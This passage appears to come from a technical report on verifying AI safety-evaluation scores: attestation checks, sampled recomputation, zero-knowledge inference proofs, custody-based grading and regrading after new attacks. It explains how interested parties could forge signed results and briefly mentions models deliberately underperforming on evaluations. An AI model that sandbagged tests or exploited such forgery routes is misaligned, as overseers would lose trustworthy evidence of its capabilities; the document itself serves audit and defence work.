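1. Verify the report. Check the certificate chain, measurement, firmware version and nonce, and compare the chip's identifier with the listed one. If any of these fails, treat the score as unsigned.
2. Check what the report covers. Go through the evaluation conditions and remove from the claim anything that rests only on the developer's word, such as the number of runs if no log recorded them.
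3. Identify who had custody. Name everyone who could have opened the case, replaced the firmware or administered the host. Do the same for every other machine whose report the verifier would accept.
4. Compare the cost of known attacks with the gain from a false pass.
5. Seek independent evidence that the result is true.
6. Grade the result, and date the grade.

The easiest steps come first. The auditor can do the first two at a desk, while the fifth may need a second server and the developer's permission to load the weights onto it.

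In step 4, the price of the attack rarely decides the matter. The parts for the recent physical attacks cost under $1,000, and the software attacks need no parts at all. Let G be what the cheat gains from a false pass, C the cost of the attack, and L the loss if somebody exposes it. Cheating stops paying when the chance of exposure is greater than

( G − C ) / L

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model a month early is worth $20 million, the attack costs $500,000 including wages, and exposure would cost the developer $1 billion. The attack is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%, and doubling the cost of the attack lowers that threshold only to 1.9%. The auditor can do more by making exposure more likely, which is one reason to look for independent evidence. The auditor also has to make the calculation separately for individuals, because a manager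 whose bonus depends on the release date, or a technician who takes a bribe, doesn't stand to lose $1 billion.

### What a valid report does to the probability

Call a result false if the agreed test of the agreed model did not produce it. Let f be the probability that the result is false before anyone looks at the report, h the probability that an honest party produces a valid report, and c the probability that a party with a false result can produce one. After a valid report, the probability that the result is false is

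f·c / ( f·c + (1 − f)·h )

Start with f at 5% and h at 99%, since honest runs sometimes crash. If a cheat succeeds 1% of the time,

0.05 × 0.01 / ( 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99 ) ≈ 0.05%

The report makes a false result about a hundred times less likely. If a cheat succeeds 90% of the time, the same formula gives about a 4.6% probability of a false result, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

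| Chance that a cheat can produce a valid report | Probability of a false result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 19% |

All the inputs are assumptions, but the table is useful for showing how much the answer depends on c, which the auditor can estimate roughly from steps 3 and 4. If the developer ran the test on its own Milan server, c is close to the value in the bottom row. If the server stood sealed at a neutral site and the verifier accepted no other chip, the value in the first or second row is a reasonable guess.

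The formula also applies when a developer offers a score and says that the attestation failed. If c is 1%, the missing report raises the probability of a false result from 5% to 84%. If c is 90%, the probability rises only to 34%, because a cheat would usually have had a report to show. Both figures assume that honest runs fail attestation only 1% of the time, which is optimistic for new software. If they fail 10% of the time, the probability with c at 1% drops from 84% to 34%.

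### Recomputing a random sample of answers

The most direct independent check is to rerun part of the test on a second machine controlled by a different party. The first enclave publishes a hash of all its answers. The auditor then chooses items at random, so nobody can know beforehand which answers will be checked. The second machine loads weights with the agreed hash, runs those items with the same settings and seed, and compares the answers. Gloria Z suggests using a mirrored confidential virtual machine, which keeps the model and the data private during the rerun as well.

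If somebody altered 5% of the outputs, 60 checks find at least one with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Large frauds are much easier to find. Raising a refusal rate from 61% to 91% means altering 30% of the answers, and ten checks would expose that 97% of the time. A swapped model would change almost every long answer. Fraud is harder to find when a score is just under a pass mark, because changing 1% of the answers may be enough to pass. In a very large test, finding a change of that size with 95% probability takes about 300 checks.

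Recomputing a result on a second machine doesn't help if the developer controls both machines, because the same attack can then falsify both results. It also can't reveal that the developer submitted the wrong model, since both machines would load the same wrong weights. The scores must also be recomputed, because checking only the answers will miss a false scoring rule.

#### Allowing for numerical differences

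Two machines running the same model can give different answers to the same question even if neither has been tampered with. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that parallel execution changes this order, and that a tiny difference can change the chosen token when the top two candidates are nearly tied. The model then generates every later token from different text.

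Changing the GPU type, GPU count or batch size can have a large effect on a model's score. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues of 12 combinations of these settings. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, even though the model always chose its most likely next token. The outputs of reasoning models diverged on almost every problem within about the first hundred tokens.

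The best remedy is to remove the differences. According to *DiFR* (2025), deterministic GPU routines can make results identical if the model, software and device stay fixed, so a verifier can rerun the model once and require an exact match. These routines slow matrix multiplication by roughly 20%. *Accelerating the Mitigation* describes routines that give identical bits even across different types of GPU. An auditor who plans to recompute should therefore specify deterministic routines, the GPU type and the batch size in the settings file before the run.

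If the machines have to differ, the check becomes statistical. The second machine can read the recorded answer up to each token and judge whether the next token was a plausible choice. Comparing whole texts would be too strict, because one early difference can change everything after it. *TOPLOC* instead stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, which anyone who has the model can check later. In its tests on several types of GPU, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

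The auditor should measure how often honest machines disagree and set the limit before seeing any results. Suppose that they disagree on 1% of items, and that a cheat would alter another 5%:

| Checks | Mismatches that raise an alarm | Honest developer accused | Cheat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 45% | 97% |
| 60 | 3 | 2% | 70% |
| 150 | 5 | 2% | 95% |

So the figure of 60 checks holds only for exact recomputation. Otherwise, anyone who treated every mismatch as fraud would accuse an honest developer nearly half the time.

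### Two manufacturers, or people in the room

Repeating the audit on a second manufacturer's enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, makes a score harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose that a cheat has a 10% chance of defeating an Intel machine and a 10% chance of defeating an AMD machine, and that the two chances are independent. The chance of forging both reports is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

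but a thief needs to break only one machine to steal the questions or the weights:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The two chances are independent only if different people have custody of the two machines. A developer with both in its own server room can attack them one after the other, so the second report adds little. Both machines may also use Nvidia GPUs and the same test image, in which case a flaw in the GPUs or the image affects both runs. The two sides can limit the loss of secrecy by sending only a random sample of the questions to the second machine, but they have to send it all the weights. They should register both runs in the plan in advance.

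An on-site evaluator can provide a different kind of evidence by choosing which server runs the test, though they can't see what its chips are executing. If they pick one of 40 identical machines at random and start the test immediately, a developer who prepared only one machine for an attack has a 2.5% chance that it will be chosen. Random selection doesn't help against an attack that needs only new firmware, because the developer can install it on all 40 machines.

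Presence also allows tests that a signed score can't replace. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators need and receive direct access to the weights for some high-stakes work. Their examples are activation probing, which reads the values inside a running model, and representation steering, which changes them. These methods may reveal signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. But the people who get this access usually have close ties to the developer, so the auditor should ask who employs them.

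### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. A program turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations. The developer proves that all of them hold by answering random challenges that depend on the commitment. In a zero-knowledge proof, the answers reveal nothing about the weights. A verifier needs only the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof, regardless of who had physical control of the computer.

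In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved benchmark scores for image classifiers, small language models and other small networks while keeping the weights private. A further proof could combine the results into one accuracy figure without revealing the individual answers. Each generated token needed its own proof, so long answers took a lot of computation to prove. They proposed publishing the answers first and proving them later, or proving only those that an auditor challenges at random.

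For some time, cryptographic proofs of inference were impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for the 2024 system zkLLM to prove a single inference on a model with seven billion parameters. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), another system took almost nine minutes on ordinary processor cores for 16 tokens of text with GPT-2 Large, an old and small model. As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues called such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

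That judgement is out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Its limits come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and from Solberg (2026), who compares FlashProve with his own system in *Sable*.

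| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second for a 4,096-token text |
| Slowdown | 72 to 94 times per GPU | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one core |
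| Hides the weights | Yes, but not the architecture | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The slowdowns have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the two systems. Anthropic compared FlashProve with standard software running the same model on eight GPUs, while Solberg compared Sable with a serving engine he wrote for it. A start-up called Attestable has announced speeds of at least 53 tokens a second, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labels them alpha results, and Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code.

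A slowdown of 70 times would be ruinous for a public chatbot, but an evaluation is a small job that runs once. For 500 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve would need

500 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 4,650 seconds

or about 78 minutes on one GPU, and checking the 500 proofs one after another would take less than two and a half hours. Speed is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for short tests.

A more important limit is that whoever makes the proof has to see the prompt, and that is normally the developer. A zero-knowledge proof therefore can't replace an enclave in a test with secret questions, although it does hide the weights from the auditor. The auditor could run the whole test in an enclave, then reveal a random sample of the questions to the developer and ask for proofs of those answers. The sampled questions would no longer be secret, and the enclave would have to run the same version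 of the model that the proof covers.

That version is a further problem, because both systems prove an integer form of the model, in which every rounding step is fixed. Solberg reports that his integer form of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different token from the 16-bit model at about one position in seven. The integer forms of two other models scored within 1.7 points of their 16-bit versions on two standard benchmarks. An auditor should treat the integer form like a quantized model and ask the developer either to deploy it or to measure how much it differs from the deployed model.

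A proof may also cover less than a reader expects. According to Solberg, a proof under FlashProve's default policy checks only the token that follows the text, which is enough for a multiple-choice letter. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but it does not require each token to be the most likely one, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes. Neither policy would cover a long agent task, which needs far more than 1,024 tokens and includes tool calls.

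Sable handles whole replies, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. He therefore recommends Sable only for models with public weights. An auditor can download such a model and run the test independently, so the proof mainly helps third parties without a suitable GPU.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the integer form by proving the ordinary floating-point calculation within set tolerances. To reduce computation, the prover opens only random samples of the work. At the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half the calculation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song says he chose these thresholds to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model. They are too loose for a safety score, where one altered token can turn a refusal into compliance. Lowering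 the thresholds to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a provider could still alter up to a tenth of the tokens. Song worked alone, and his full proofs so far cover only small models.

For now, proofs are best suited to spot checks on short answers. New attacks on processors don't weaken them, but their software can still have faults. Anthropic's team checked the protocol with a proof assistant but, according to Help Net Security, doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

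### Four grades

The grades below are this report's own proposal, not a published standard. A "party with an interest" is anyone who gains from a false result. This is usually the developer, but it can also be a hosting company that has invested in the developer. An independent check is one that would probably have failed if the signed result were false, and that the same people could not have faked with the same attack.

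| Grade | Custody | Corroboration | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No party with an interest could reach the machine | At least one independent check agrees | Strong evidence, suitable for high-stakes decisions |
| B | No party with an interest could reach the machine | None | Good evidence for decisions that somebody can reverse |
| B | A party with an interest had access, but not the access that any published attack needs | At least one independent check agrees | The same |
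| C | As in the row above | None | Protection against mistakes and outsiders; otherwise the developer's word |
| D | A party with an interest had the access that a published attack needs, or the report failed a check | Any | An unsigned claim; judge other evidence on its own |

The grade applies only to what the report covers. A report with no evidence about the system prompt can still earn an A, but then the claim can't cover the system prompt. For the same reason, an A doesn't indicate whether the test was good.

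A grade of D means that the signature can't prove whether the party with access was honest, so it doesn't imply that anyone cheated. If the auditor has recomputed the answers on a neutral machine, the auditor can grade that second run as separate evidence.

In the trial that Trask and colleagues describe, for example, Google both made the model and hosted the TDX machine. The attestation would therefore be a D for an outsider who needed to rule out misconduct by Google. But the trial was meant to keep questions and weights from leaking between organisations that were willing to cooperate, and the grade doesn't measure how well it did that.

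### Why people disagree about attestation

Proponents compare attestation with what auditors have without it. Trask and colleagues point out that an evaluator who uses a developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question in plain text and relies on contracts and promises not to keep logs. A signed report from a machine the developer can't easily read is a clear improvement on that. Gloria Z adds that companies already build enclaves into private AI products because customers want them. Auditors could reuse those enclaves, which is easier than persuading companies to build a separate system for compliance.

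Song objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's root keys, firmware and resistance to leaks. This objection stands, because outsiders can't inspect how manufacturers design and make their chips. Gloria Z, who is broadly in favour of attestation, calls this the biggest problem. She sees no settled design for replacing the manufacturers' control of the keys, except perhaps circuits that derive a key from tiny physical differences between chips. Song also objects that attestation ties the method to certain GPUs and leaves out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. That objection may be weakening, since Gloria Z reports that Google's design for private AI mentions TPU enclaves.

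Much of the dispute disappears once each side names the adversary it has in mind.

| Adversary | What it can do | What attestation adds |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who makes a mistake | Load the wrong model or send questions to a log | A great deal |
| An intruder, or another customer of the cloud company | Attack the machine through software | A great deal, if the firmware is current |
| A developer that hosts its own evaluation | Replace firmware and touch the memory | Little on its own; more if someone else keeps the machine |
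| A state with influence over a chip maker | Obtain false certificates or hidden access | Almost nothing on its own |

Trask and colleagues write about the first two rows, and assume that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude. Gloria Z accepts that assumption for commercial products. For a treaty between states, she expects an adversary with large intelligence services, leverage over chip makers and prior access to the data centres. She thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable in that case. Attestation could therefore suit a company's customers and still be too weak for a treaty.

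Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, start from the last row and ask what hardware would satisfy rival states. They propose sealing the AI chip, all its memory and a separate checking processor in one enclosure that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. An attacker would then have to break the seal to reach a memory slot. The design would have to be fully open to inspection, and the enclosure would have to withstand attacks by states. They are confident that some version can be built, but expect early ones to compromise on security, so an auditor can't order one today. They also describe making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform as a very difficult open problem, and better hardware wouldn't solve it.

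Some disagreement remains even among people who assume the same adversary. Gloria Z regards the many published attacks as faults that engineers can find and repair, and points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which some Chromebooks contain. The evidence so far supports her on firmware flaws, which manufacturers have patched within months, but not on physical attacks on memory, which Intel and AMD have declined to fix. An auditor who has to decide this year should assume that these memory attacks will keep working on the servers now in use.

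A signature may also make people careless. In the probability example, an easily forged report does no harm because it barely changes the estimate, but it does do harm if a regulator sees a valid signature and cancels the inspection. That is a reason to print the grade next to every signed score and never to accept a signature in place of custody.

### When somebody publishes a new attack

A grade depends on what people knew when the auditor gave it. Gloria Z advises treating old firmware as insecure once a flaw is known and a patch exists. That is the right rule for accepting new reports, but old results need more care because a flaw matters only if somebody with a motive could have used it.

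The auditor should save the certificates and the custody record with each full report. When a new attack becomes known, they can search those files for the affected processors and firmware, then check who had the access the attack requires.

| What the new attack does | What to regrade | Whether an earlier log entry helps |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts a signing key | Results for which a party with an interest had access to any machine the verifier would accept | Yes, against forgeries made after the entry |
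| Forges the measurement | Results from affected machines that a party with an interest controlled during the run | No, because the forger would have acted before the entry |
| Reads an enclave's memory | The secrecy of the questions and weights | No |
| Exploits a flaw in the test image | Every result with that measurement that somebody could have attacked during the run | No |
| Gives access to a manufacturer's root key | Every result under that root | Yes, against forgeries made after the entry |

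An early log entry helps only partly, because the auditor rarely knows when a theft happened, and attacks exist before anyone publishes them. A result logged in October 2025 predates the publication of Fabricked by six months, but the researchers and AMD already knew about the flaw by then, and others may have found it without telling anyone.

Suppose a developer ran the test on its own AMD Turin server with the firmware of the time. A careful auditor would have graded the result C, because no published attack applied to that setup. In April 2026 the new attack lowers the grade to D, whatever the log shows. If a neutral company had kept the server and nobody else could replace its firmware, the result would have been a B and would stay one. If the new attack doesn't affect an independent check, that check keeps its value and the auditor can grade it separately.

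The auditor should review the secrecy of the questions separately from the accuracy of the score. If someone read the questions during the run, the score may still be accurate, but later models could have been trained on those questions. The auditor should then retire the question set, or at least stop comparing new scores with old ones.

Flaws in the test program are easier to handle, because readers can reject every report that carries the faulty version's measurement. The auditor should publish each changed grade and the reason for it in the same log as the original result, and tell anyone known to have relied on that result. If a decision still depends on the result, rerunning the test on a sound machine is better than arguing about the original run.

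### Wording for an audit report

A reader of an audit report needs to see who could have falsified the result and what the auditor did about it. The details in this model paragraph are invented:

> On 14 March 2027, Model K refused 412 of the 500 requests in our private question set. One AMD server ran the test once, as the public plan required, in a data centre that neither we nor the developer own. Both sides inspected and sealed the server beforehand, and the seals were intact afterwards. The signed report covers the weights, test code, questions, system prompt, sampling settings and scoring. After the server published a hash of all its answers, we chose 150 at random and recomputed them on a server at another company's site. Two differed, which is below the limit of five we had set in advance. We grade the result A, which means we think it very unlikely that anyone falsified it. The grade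 is not a judgement that the model is safe. We did not test the filters or tools in the public service, and we cannot rule out that the model underperformed on purpose. We know of no published attack that the developer could have used with the access it had, and we will review the grade if one appears.

For a C, the auditor would have to cut the sentences about the data centre, the seals and the second server, and could write instead: "The developer kept the server, and nobody has checked the answers independently. The signature makes an accidental error less likely, but the result otherwise depends on trusting the developer." The auditor should avoid writing "cryptographically verified" without saying what was verified, because many readers will assume it was the model's safety.
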